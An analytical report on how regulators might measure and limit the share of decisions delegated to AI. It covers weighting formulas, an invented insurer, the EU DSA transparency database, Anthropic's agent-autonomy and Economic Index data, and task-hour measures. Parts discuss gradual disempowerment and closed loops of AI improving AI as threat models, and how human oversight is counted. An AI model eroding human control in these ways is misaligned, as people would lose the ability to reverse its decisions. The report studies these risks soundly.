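# Measuring the share of decisions delegated to AI, for use in regulation

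## What a delegation share is and why a regulator might limit it

A delegation share is the fraction of a defined set of decisions that artificial intelligence (AI) makes. If a bank rules on 1,000 loan applications in a month, and its AI software decides 400 of them without anyone at the bank reviewing them, the bank's delegation share for loan applications that month is 40%. The set can cover one department or a whole economy. Some writers on AI risk want governments to track delegation shares, and some of them would also restrict how much AI decides. Both policies require someone to define what counts in the fraction, and reasonable people can define it in ways that give very different shares for the same company.

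### The parts of the fraction

A decision here means a choice between alternatives in a particular case that then takes effect. A landlord who picks one of five applicants for a flat has made a decision, and reading the applications was work towards it. Other cases are less clear. A spam filter sorts 300 messages a week into two folders, and this could count as 300 decisions by the filter or one decision by the person who installed it.

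Delegation means letting someone else make a choice while keeping the power to take it back. A parent who hands a teenager £60 for the week's shopping has delegated the choice of food. If the teenager instead writes a list every week and the parent approves it at a glance, the parent decides on paper but the teenager decides in practice. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide formal authority, and control in practice real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, summarises their point as saying that real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a worse version, in which an organisation puts a person into the chain of delegation who has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there mainly to absorb the liability.

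A fully automated decision takes effect without any person acting on that case, and it plainly counts as delegated. An AI-drafted approval is a decision that AI proposes and a person approves. It might count in full, in part or not at all, and the choice matters a great deal.

A related pair of words is automation and augmentation. Automation is AI doing a task in a person's place, and augmentation is AI helping a person who still does it. A driverless taxi that picks its own route is automation. A satnav that suggests a route to a driver, who knows the town and sometimes ignores it, is augmentation. (What about a driver who has obeyed every instruction for a year and no longer knows the way?)

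A delegation share is the number of decisions AI made divided by the total number in the body of decisions being measured. If a recipe app picks two of a family's seven dinners this week, the share is 29%. Counting the week's seven lunches too, all chosen by the family, lowers the share to 14%, even though the app made the same two decisions.

A slightly more general formula covers every version of the measure:

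delegation share = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each numbered item is one decision, where *a* is how far AI made it, from 0 (a person alone) to 1 (AI alone), and *w* is how much it counts. If every *w* is 1 and every *a* is either 0 or 1, the formula just counts decisions, as in the bank's 400 out of 1,000. If *w* is the money at stake, a mortgage counts for more than an overdraft.

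The number of decisions AI is involved in is easily confused with how much of each decision it makes. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a scoring scheme for businesses, includes a question on what fraction of a firm's recurring decisions are "AI recommended or fully automated". The answer band from 10% to 30% is paired with human approval, and the band above 55% is paired with full automation and human review of exceptions only. No band fits a firm in which AI drafts 90% of decisions and a person approves every one.

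### Why anyone wants the number

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for such a limit. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also depend on human labour and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people fed and willing to cooperate. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply weakens both people's influence and that incentive. Competition speeds this up, because a company that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to one that delegates decisions to AI. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does what its owner asked.

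Ordinary statistics might not show that decisions are shifting to AI. In the milder of the scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues describe, GDP grows fast and people may stay well off while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. They therefore call for indicators of human influence itself. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. They also suggest measuring the fraction of "major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems" and the scale of unsupervised AI spending, both of which bear directly on delegation.

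The passage defines none of the terms a statistician would need. "Major" could mean expensive, hard to reverse, or taken by the board. A penny on the price of milk is trivial in one shop but large across 2,000 of them. "Primarily" doesn't settle how to count a plan that an AI wrote and a chief executive signed. It is also unclear whether "unsupervised" covers a purchasing agent that spends freely all year within a budget a manager approved in January, since the manager supervised the budget but nobody supervised the purchases. The two measures also differ in kind, because one is a fraction and the other, the scale of spending, is an amount that can rise simply because the economy has grown.

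The research questions that Kulveit and colleagues leave to others include how to tell beneficial augmentation from a harmful displacement of human influence, and where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Without an answer to the second question, a regulator has no obvious place to set a limit. That question was still open in mid-2026, when *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeated the same list and added that even within military AI, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it.

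*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same drift, in which control slips away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save time or money. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measures closer to something an inspector could count. For software operations, these are the fraction of deployments, repairs and changes to access credentials that AI tools initiate, and the rate at which people override the tools. The paper predicts that the share of machine-originated decisions will rise, and real human interventions will become rarer, in organisations that make AI easier to deploy without strengthening the limits on its authority. The paper is theoretical, and nobody has yet checked this prediction against data. Counting what AI initiates could also include cases where a person makes the decision, such as when an AI raises an alarm that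 an engineer then investigates and resolves.

A serious objection to reading much into a delegation share is that it doesn't measure whether people can take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. The existential concern begins when they permanently lose those ways. On this view, an insurer that lets software settle 90% of its claims is in decent shape if it could go back to human adjusters next month. An insurer that delegates only 30% may be worse off if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work.

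As the objection says, the share measures how much AI decides, not whether people can take those decisions back. But the two are probably related. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes infrastructure and markets eventually becoming so entangled with AI that nobody can separate them without risking collapse, and heavy delegation is how they get there. A rising share would then be a reason to check whether people can still take the decisions back.

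The argument is most pressing for the companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how these companies are passing their own research to AI agents, starting with the execution of the work, then the review of it, and in time the decisions about what to study and what to release. Some companies already publish figures on how far this has gone. Pistillo and colleagues think that most existing metrics record how much work AI does, which is a poor guide to who is in charge. They also warn that an aggregate share can hide what matters most. If a laboratory has ten equal lines of research, and AI runs one of them from end to end while humans run the other nine, its overall share is only 10%, even though it contains a closed loop of AI improving AI.

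### A cap, a disclosure duty and a trigger

A regulator who accepts some of these arguments has several tools, which differ greatly in what they require of the measurement. A cap limits the share, for example by barring any insurer from letting AI settle more than half of its claims. A disclosure duty requires an organisation to report its share without limiting it. A trigger attaches legal consequences to a single decision if it meets a condition, such as having been made by software alone.

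A limited search of laws, bills and policy papers up to November 2026 found no cap on a delegation share, either in force or formally proposed. The closest was a recommendation published that month by an expert panel that California Governor Gavin Newsom convened. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the panel recommended a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the same recommendation as allowing government limits on the use of AI to design AI. The legislature would have to turn the panel's recommendations into bills.

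A cap of that kind would need a unit too. The unit might be a share of research decisions, but it could as easily be computing power. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) works out a formal cap-and-trade system that limits AI computation in order to cut emissions. Computation is easier for a regulator to measure than a share of decisions, because a meter can count it and nobody has to judge whether a person or an AI did the work.

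Disclosure has more support than limits. Pistillo and colleagues want a common standard under which AI companies would tell governments how much review and decision-making they have handed over to AI, with independent examiners checking the reports. They say California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report automation levels, which grade how work is divided between people and machines on an ordered scale. According to CalMatters, the California panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

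Legislators have mostly chosen triggers. California's No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 (SB 947) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer who relies primarily on such a system must have a person "corroborate" its output and must then notify the worker (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill of the same name (Bloomberg Government, *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*), but he signed this one on 30 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. In the US Senate, the No Robot Bosses Act would restrict employers from relying "predominantly" on automated systems in consequential employment decisions (Biometric Update, *US senators target AI, biometric surveillance in the workplace*).

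Another approach reserves whole kinds of decision for people. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law, under which Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be extremely explicit when it hands over a major question. He suggests that people might likewise have to design the critical risk thresholds for AI systems themselves, or at least closely instruct and oversee any AI that does so. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) sorts decisions by risk. AI may propose medium-risk decisions under mandatory supervision, but in high-risk ones, such as those involving surgical robots, it may only support a person who decides. Pistillo and colleagues would have AI companies list the decisions they keep for humans, including those about large training runs and shutdowns. Bills can also target decisions in particular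 fields. Brodner (2026), in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*, reports that New Jersey is considering four bills that target AI in employment, housing and insurance decisions.

None of these rules requires measuring a delegation share, which is a large part of their appeal, but they also take no account of how many decisions are delegated. An employer who dismisses 500 people a year on software's recommendation meets those two duties as well as one who does it once, provided a manager corroborates each case and each worker receives a notice. If the danger lies in the total, as Kulveit and colleagues believe, it can grow even when every employer fully complies with a case-by-case rule.

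A cap would limit the total share of decisions delegated to AI, but whether an insurer could lawfully let software settle one more claim in December would depend on how it had handled all its other claims since January. A cap also requires far better measurement than a disclosure duty does. If one method puts a firm's share at 45% and another at 55%, the disclosed figure is imprecise, but under a 50% cap, whether the firm is breaking the law depends on the method. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and an ambiguous definition is the easiest way to do that.

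### An invented insurer

This table shows how ambiguous a delegation share can be, using an invented company that decides 100,000 insurance claims a year in three streams. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Stream (invented data) | Claims a year | Average claim | Who decides | Time per claim by hand | Claims denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70,000 | $200 | AI alone | 6 minutes | 2% |
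| B | 25,000 | $2,000 | AI drafts; a person approves in 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 20% |
| C | 5,000 | $40,000 | People | 4 hours | 20% |

Software pays claims for cracked phone screens, people debate claims for house fires, and a reviewer clicks through drafts for the claims in between. Even for this ordinary process, the company's delegation share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on choices the regulator must make before looking at any claims.

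The regulator can measure the share by number of claims, by the hours they would take by hand, or by the dollars at stake. Stream A has by far the most claims but the fewest hours and dollars, while stream C has the most of both. A regulator who cares about harm might count only consequential decisions, those whose effect on a person or organisation is large or hard to reverse. It would then have to decide whether refusing someone $200 is consequential.

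In stream B, reviewers spend two minutes approving an AI-drafted decision on a claim that would take thirty minutes by hand. They might be experts who can check the draft properly in that time, or they might be approving it by reflex. The regulator needs an approval weight, which is the fraction from 0 to 1 of each such approval that counts as delegated, but can't work it out from the table alone.

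The share also depends on which decisions are counted. The people in stream C may work from a fraud score inside software that the insurer bought from another firm, in which case classing their decisions as human overstates their role. The denominator can also change. If AI makes it practical to rule separately on every line of every claim, the insurer will soon be making a million decisions a year instead of 100,000, most of them tiny and nearly all of them made by machine. Someone also has to supply the figures, whether from the claims system's logs or from a manager's estimate on a survey form.

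## Counting individual decisions

If every decision counts equally, the obvious unit for the hypothetical insurer is one claim. Software alone decides the 70,000 claims in stream A, which are 70% of the total. Counting the 25,000 AI-drafted approvals in stream B as well raises the delegated share to 95%. If each approval counts only in part, the share is 70% plus 25% times the approval weight, so a weight of one half gives 82.5%.

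The calculation is simple because claims are easy to count. Most decisions organisations make are harder to count, and even counting claims requires some rules.

### What makes a decision countable

To be counted, a decision needs a starting event, an ending event, someone it affects, and a record that an outsider can inspect. For example, a decision on an insurance claim starts when the claimant files and ends with the payment or refusal letter. It affects the claimant, and the claims system keeps the record.

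A well-chosen starting event keeps one case from counting twice. If a decision starts whenever software scores a claim, a claimant who sends in a forgotten receipt adds a second decision, because the software scores the claim again.

The ending event matters when people appeal. Software refuses 2% of the claims in stream A, or 1,400. Suppose all of these claimants appeal and a person rules on each appeal. If an appeal counts as a new decision, AI made 70,000 of 101,400 decisions, or 69.0%. If only the final answer counts, AI made 68,600 of 100,000, or 68.6%. The difference is small here, but it grows with the refusal rate. If a benefits office's software decides 1,000 applications and refuses half, and everyone refused appeals to a person, the office could report AI's share as either 67% or 50%.

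Counting only decisions that affect someone outside the organisation excludes internal steps. If software sorts the insurer's claims into the three streams and each sorting counts as a decision, AI makes 170,000 of 200,000 decisions, and the fully automated share rises from 70% to 85%. Excluding the sorting seems right because no claimant gets or loses money by it, but the count then omits a step that determines whether a person ever looks at the claim.

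Deciding what the record should hold is harder. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes reserves such records for matters that were unsettled, meaning that no one could have decided them just by looking or by mechanically applying an agreed rule.

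That would be a poor rule for counting, though it is a sensible way to choose which decisions deserve a careful record. If software pays for cracked phone screens by a fixed rule, nothing was unsettled, so all 70,000 claims in stream A drop out. The insurer's fully automated share falls to zero, and its share with AI-drafted approvals becomes 25,000 out of 30,000, or 83%. A delegation count should probably include routine decisions, because making a judgement routine is one of the main ways of handing it to a machine.

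### The largest existing count

The European Union already counts content moderation decisions on a very large scale. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, a hosting service that restricts a user's content or account must send that user a statement of reasons. Online platforms must also file each statement, without personal data, in a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

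The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms for the 180 days before 2 September 2026, or about 21 million a day. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. By 16 November the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements, according to Brandes.

The 43% figure is an actual delegation share for a whole industry. The format behind it, which the European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out, includes most of what is needed to count individual decisions.

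| What the count needs | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Starting event | Date the user posted the content; whether a notice or the platform's own initiative prompted the decision |
| Ending event | Date the restriction begins and the kind of restriction, such as removal, demotion or account suspension |
| Who it affects | Type of account, business or private (optional); no personal data |
| Record | An identifier unique within the platform; the facts relied on; the legal or contractual ground |
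| Who found the content | Automated detection: yes or no |
| Who decided | Automated decision: fully, partially or not automated |

The official list gives two possible values for the detection field and three for the decision field. But an error example on the same page, evidently out of date, still lists only "Yes" and "No" for the decision field.

The format usefully separates detection from decision. If software flags a video and a moderator then watches it and takes it down, the platform can report automated detection and a human decision. A count of everything AI initiates would attribute the removal to the software.

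The three-way decision field is less helpful because "partially" covers everything between full automation and none. It could include a decision where a moderator approves a drafted removal in two seconds and one where a moderator spends ten minutes with an automated translation. The headline figure of 43% excludes all partially automated decisions. These could make up any part of the remaining 57%, so the share of decisions with some automation could be anywhere from 43% to 100%.

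Even with this format, what counts as one decision can still be disputed. The sample record in the schema covers four restrictions: disabling a piece of content, ending the user's payments, suspending the service and suspending the account. These count as one record, but would count as four in a database that required a separate record for each restriction.

A larger problem is that platforms file records only when they restrict something, not when software or a moderator reviews a post and leaves it up. The 43% is therefore a share of restrictions, and the share across all moderation decisions could be much higher or lower.

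Under the same rule, the insurer would file a record only when it refused a claim, which would mean 1,400 records for stream A, 5,000 for stream B and 1,000 for stream C. Its fully automated share would be 19% instead of 70%, and its share with AI-drafted approvals would be 86% instead of 95%. Because software makes most of this insurer's decisions but few of its refusals, a regulator who saw only the refusals could easily conclude that people made most of the decisions.

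### What platforms put in the records

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) is an early legal and empirical study of the database. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. It found that the platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and that the structure was itself partly inadequate for what they had to report.

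Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, repeated the exercise on later data from the same eight platforms.

| Platform | Records, first 100 days (from 25 September 2023) | Records, March to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 184.8 million | 646.1 million |
| Instagram | 8.1 million | 300.8 million |
| Facebook | 79.1 million | 260.2 million |
| Pinterest | 60.3 million | 81.9 million |
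| YouTube | 19.2 million | 36.3 million |
| Snapchat | 1.1 million | 2.3 million |
| X | 0.5 million | 0.6 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.04 million | 0.3 million |

Tessa and colleagues give the total for the later period as 1.58 billion, but the platform figures they list sum to about 1.33 billion. By those figures, TikTok filed nearly half of the records and more than 2,000 times as many as LinkedIn. Any share calculated across all the platforms will therefore mostly reflect how TikTok and Meta's Facebook and Instagram fill in the form.

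Instagram's daily rate rose about fifteenfold between the two periods. The platform may have restricted far more content, or it may have begun filing records for restrictions it was already making, and the counts alone can't show which.

The automation entries are even harder to believe. X marked 99% of its records from the last 100 days of the later period as purely manual, and the delay between posting and restriction was zero days in every case. Most of X's records concerned synthetic media, which people find hard to spot in large numbers. Tessa and colleagues call the pattern implausible, and it had not improved since the database opened. Earlier work also found that X's entries contradicted its own transparency reports.

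Facebook and Instagram have a similar mismatch. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) recounts that their transparency reports described extensive fully automated moderation, while their records in the database showed none. The two platforms account for about 42% of the records in the table's second column. If both changed only how they filled in that field, the pooled share could move by tens of percentage points.

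YouTube's records illustrate how one choice could be counted as many decisions. Its filings jumped on 21 July 2024, mostly because of restrictions on advertisements for "other restricted businesses". *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) found that all of these decisions were automatic. Another jump, on 30 September, concerned fraudulent advertising, and the paper found that every decision was recorded as manual. Moderators may have ruled on each advertisement, but if one person made a ruling and software applied it to the whole batch, the database counts a single human decision many times.

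Some of the records are clearly wrong. On 10 May 2024 TikTok filed more than 12,000 records that dated the restriction before the user posted the content. These were about 0.1% of its records for the day, but a simple check would have caught them. Facebook and Pinterest filed a small number of exact duplicates, even though each record is meant to have its own identifier.

Platforms fill in required fields, but the entries may be worthless. Brandes had a language model grade 25 recent statements from 25 platforms, then checked its grades. All 25 statements identified who decided, which takes only the platform's name and a value in the automation field, but 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", where the facts should go. Another admitted that it didn't know when the content was posted and had entered the date of the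 decision so that the upload would go through.

Copying the date like that would produce the zero delays in X's records, though this is only a guess about X. The automation field has the same weakness as the date field, because a record doesn't show whether its "not automated" entry is true. Researchers noticed the problem at Facebook and Instagram only because another document described the same decisions.

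The Commission has since tried to align the two kinds of document. On 1 July 2025 it changed the database format to match new rules for transparency reports, and the first reports under those rules were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The figures for X, Facebook and Instagram predate the change, so they may not describe the records behind the 43%. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first systematic evaluation of reporting quality under the new rules, and its title suggests that problems remain. The Commission also runs consistency checks, some of which can change the database's contents (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Anyone tracking a share over several years would therefore need to keep a copy of the data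 as it stood at the time.

Decisions are easier to count in tax and benefits offices than on social media platforms. A tax return starts the decision, the assessment ends it, and the office keeps a file whatever the outcome. A tax office could publish the fraction of assessments issued without an official opening the case. It would still need a rule for classifying assessments in which an official checks one flagged deduction and leaves the other forty lines to the software.

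### When software agents do the work

Content moderation produces a record because the law requires platforms to notify users. An AI agent (an AI system that acts by using software tools) produces a long trail of steps, most of which don't concern outsiders. An agent fixing a fault in a website might open a dozen files, search for an error message, edit two lines, run a test, undo one edit and run the test again. It isn't obvious whether to count that as one decision, six or several dozen.

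Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who connect their own software to its Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified each call from its context. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

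The 73% figure doesn't mean that 27% of decisions were delegated to AI. Anthropic checked some of the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible at that point. Actual involvement may be higher, because a customer may have staff who review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them. And a person who is in the loop "in some way" hasn't necessarily decided anything.

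A deeper problem is that the sample consists of calls, so an agent that makes many calls appears in it many times. If one agent makes 199 calls to repair a program while an engineer watches, and another makes a single call to refuse a customer a refund with nobody watching, a person is in the loop for 99.5% of the calls but for only one of the two jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample overrepresents long chains of calls, and it has no reliable way to group calls by job to correct for this. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of all the calls.

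The overall share of calls with human involvement also depends on the mix of tasks. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on the most complex. If customers moved to harder tasks, the overall share would fall even if they supervised tasks of each difficulty as closely as before. Some calls may also have had no effect in the world. Anthropic can't tell whether an agent's financial trades went through, and it thinks many of the riskiest-looking actions were tests.

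A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Its section "Who decides what" describes a classifier that lists every meaningful decision in a session and attributes each one to the user or to Claude. The classifier separates planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

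This is much closer to a delegation share, and it gives two of them: Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions and 80% of the execution decisions. Combining them requires knowing how many decisions of each kind there were. If planning decisions are a fraction *p* of the list, and every session resembles the average, then

Claude's share = 0.3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*)

If AI makes 30% of planning decisions and 80% of execution decisions, its overall share is 55% when there are equal numbers of each, and 70% when there are four execution decisions for every planning decision. A classifier that lists every choice of variable name will therefore move the share towards 80%, while one that lists only the big choices will move it towards 30%.

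A typical session in the same data has about four prompts from the user, and each prompt sets off about ten actions by Claude. If every prompt and every action counts as one decision, Claude makes about 40 of the 44 decisions, or 91%. The measured share for one group of programmers over seven months is therefore 30%, 55%, 70%, 80% or 91%, depending on the unit counted.

The classifier's accuracy is also hard to check. Anthropic says that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, a modest standard. It also says that sessions may be too long and complicated for human labels to be treated as correct. The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Claude presumably makes the largest share of decisions in those sessions.

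Human decisions also get harder to find. In Anthropic's tool-call study, new Claude Code users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which is plausible, although a company that sells agents has reason to favour that interpretation. Such supervision is hard to count because someone who watches carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as someone who isn't watching.

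The most workable unit for counting an agent's decisions may be the effect. A decision would end when something changes for a person or organisation outside the agent, such as when a payment leaves, a message goes out or new code reaches customers. The steps before that would count as work towards the decision. An agent that reads thirty documents and then refuses a refund would have made one decision, as a clerk would have. However, this method would leave out planning. A person who chose the whole design of a program and a person who typed "make it better" would each be recorded as the owner of one release.

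### Signs of a badly chosen unit

A regulator can test a unit of counting before relying on it by having two people independently count the decisions in the same week of logs. If one finds 400 and the other finds 9,000, more training won't help much, because the definition is too vague about what counts as one decision.

Another warning sign is a total that changes when nothing has changed for the people affected. Suppose an update makes an agent check each address twice before posting a parcel. If each tool call counts as a decision, AI's apparent share rises, even though the same parcels go to the same houses. An organisation could also change its total on purpose by bundling or splitting decisions. Even without manipulation, cheap software tends to increase the number of decisions to count.

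It also helps to recalculate the share without the most common type of decision. Without stream A, the insurer's fully automated share falls from 70% to zero, so the 70% comes entirely from small claims. The figure is still correct, but a regulator should know this before comparing the insurer with one that covers only house fires.

It is also a bad sign when staff have to invent an answer to fill in a field. For example, a form may require the time at which a person took over from the software. If the person worked on the case with the software all afternoon, there was no such time, but staff will enter one anyway, and it will look as exact as the others.

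The last test is whether anyone could object to the choice. If no one could ever want it reversed, it was probably a step towards a decision rather than a decision itself. A claimant can object to a refusal, and a user can object to losing an account, but nobody can sensibly object to an agent opening the fourth of twelve files.

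## Counting tasks and working hours

A count of decisions gives an insurance claim for a cracked phone screen the same weight as one for a house fire. Measuring work in hours avoids this. The standard method among economists who study automation is to split each job into tasks, judge which tasks a machine performs, and weight each task by the time it takes. In the formula for a delegation share, *w* becomes the hours a task would take a person, and *a* is the part of the task that AI does.

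### From jobs to tasks

The usual list of tasks for American jobs comes from O*NET, a public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It lists some 19,000 tasks across roughly 900 occupations. Its ratings cover how important each task is and how often workers do it, but not how long it takes, so a researcher who wants to weight tasks by time has to find or estimate the times.

Suppose a letting agent's 40-hour week consists of answering enquiries (10 hours), showing flats (16), checking references (4), choosing tenants (2) and drawing up leases (8). If AI answers the enquiries, checks the references and draws up the leases, it does three of the five tasks, or 60%, and 22 of the 40 hours, or 55%. The agent still chooses the tenants, the decision that applicants care about. If AI chose the tenants and the agent did everything else, AI's share of the hours would be only 5%. Important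 choices often take little time, so a measure weighted by hours barely counts them.

Many task-based figures also measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, rather than use, the share for which people use it. Exposure measures for large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, go back to *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with software built on it, could at least halve the time it took with no loss of quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

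A person may therefore still do an exposed task, but in half the time. If AI could halve the paperwork, all three of the insurer's streams might count as exposed, including the house fires. The insurer's exposure would then be 100%, even though people decide every claim in stream C. Exposure also rises whenever a better model comes out, whether or not the insurer has installed it, so limiting exposure would be a poor way to limit delegation.

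Records of use are closer to what a regulator wants. Anthropic's Economic Index reports match conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks. Anthropic's *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (2026) reports that in 36% of jobs, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in January 2025. Pooling later samples raised the figure to 49%. Pooling tends to raise such a figure because a task that appears in one sample still counts if it is missing from the others. A task can also count for a whole occupation even if most people in that occupation have never tried AI for it.

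Anthropic then adjusts for how long each task takes, how often workers do it and how often Claude succeeds at it. On the adjusted measure, AI affects data entry keyers and radiologists much more than on the simple count of tasks, and teachers and software developers less. But the adjusted score is the share of a worker's duties that AI *could* successfully perform, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than the simple count is.

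Surveying workers gives yet another figure. For the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's index, about 9,700 Claude users estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were higher than the share of tasks seen in Claude conversations for their occupations, but lower than the theoretical share. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. An insurer that surveyed its most experienced staff would therefore report a lower share than one that surveyed its trainees, even if both used the same software.

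### Automation and augmentation in the Economic Index

The Economic Index also sorts conversations into automation and augmentation, which makes it one of the few regular series on how people divide work with AI. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), the full report on data from November 2025, uses five types of interaction, two of which count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user mostly reports results for Claude to fix. In the other three types, which count as augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude over several rounds, learns something from Claude, or has Claude check the user's own work.

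On Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, the split moved like this during 2025:

| Sample | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 55% |
| March 2025 | 42% | 55% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

Automation overtook augmentation in August and fell behind again three months later. Most of the swing came from directive conversations, which rose from 27% in January to 39% in August and then dropped to 32%. Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is still towards automation, but slower than it appeared in August.

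The reversal held in the next sample. Augmentation made up 53% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Anthropic's March 2026 report describes a slight rise in augmentation both there and among customers who connect their own software to Claude. The main text of the June edition gives no overall split, but rates how much Claude decides on a scale from 1 to 5. It finds that Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points higher than ordinary chats and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

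These shifts would cause problems if a law relied on the figures. A rule that applied whenever automation exceeded augmentation would have taken effect in August 2025 and lapsed by November. Under a cap of 47% on automated conversations, the site would have complied in March, broken the law in August and complied again in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, may have caused the swing back. Companies whose staff use Claude could therefore have moved in and out of compliance because Anthropic changed its product.

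The choice of week may also explain some of the movement. Until the June edition, each report used a seven-day sample. In the continuous data that replaced those samples, personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. A regulator could avoid reacting to spikes like the one in August by requiring four quarterly readings above the limit before acting, but this would delay action by most of a year when the rise was real.

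The total also depends on which customers it includes. In the September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. If the Claude.ai share is 49%, a pool with a quarter of its traffic from businesses would be 56% automated, and an evenly split pool would be 63% automated. Anthropic expects tasks to move from the chatbot to the business interface as they become more reliable. The pooled share could then rise even if the share on each service stayed the same.

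A more basic problem with treating the automated share as a delegation share is that handing over work is different from handing over decisions. The June edition gives "translate this document" as its example of a directive request, so it counts as automation. But the same edition lists translation among the outputs where Claude has the least autonomy, because the original text largely determines the answer. Someone who has Claude translate a contract hands over a lot of work but few choices. A user who spends twenty minutes discussing with Claude which of two job applicants to hire, and then follows its advice, may have handed over the choice, even though the conversation counts as augmentation.

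The denominator is also unsuitable for a limit on delegation in the economy because it includes only conversations with one company's AI and leaves out work that people do without AI. Computer and mathematical tasks make up about a third of conversations on Claude.ai, but only about 4% of US workers are in computer and mathematical occupations. AI may be doing a tiny fraction of the country's work even if 45% of conversations are automated.

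### Hours spent using AI

Surveys of working time cover the whole workforce, which solves the denominator problem. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have repeatedly surveyed American adults about how often and for how long they use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) at work. They estimated that workers spent 5.7% of all working hours using it in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024. The share of hours is more informative than an adoption rate, the share of firms or people who report any use of AI, because somebody who tries a chatbot once a month adds almost nothing to the hours.

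Hours of AI use are a bad guide to hours delegated, and can overstate or understate them. A lawyer might spend three hours arguing with a chatbot about a clause and then write it herself, delegating nothing. Another lawyer might get a finished contract from a one-minute request and sign it.

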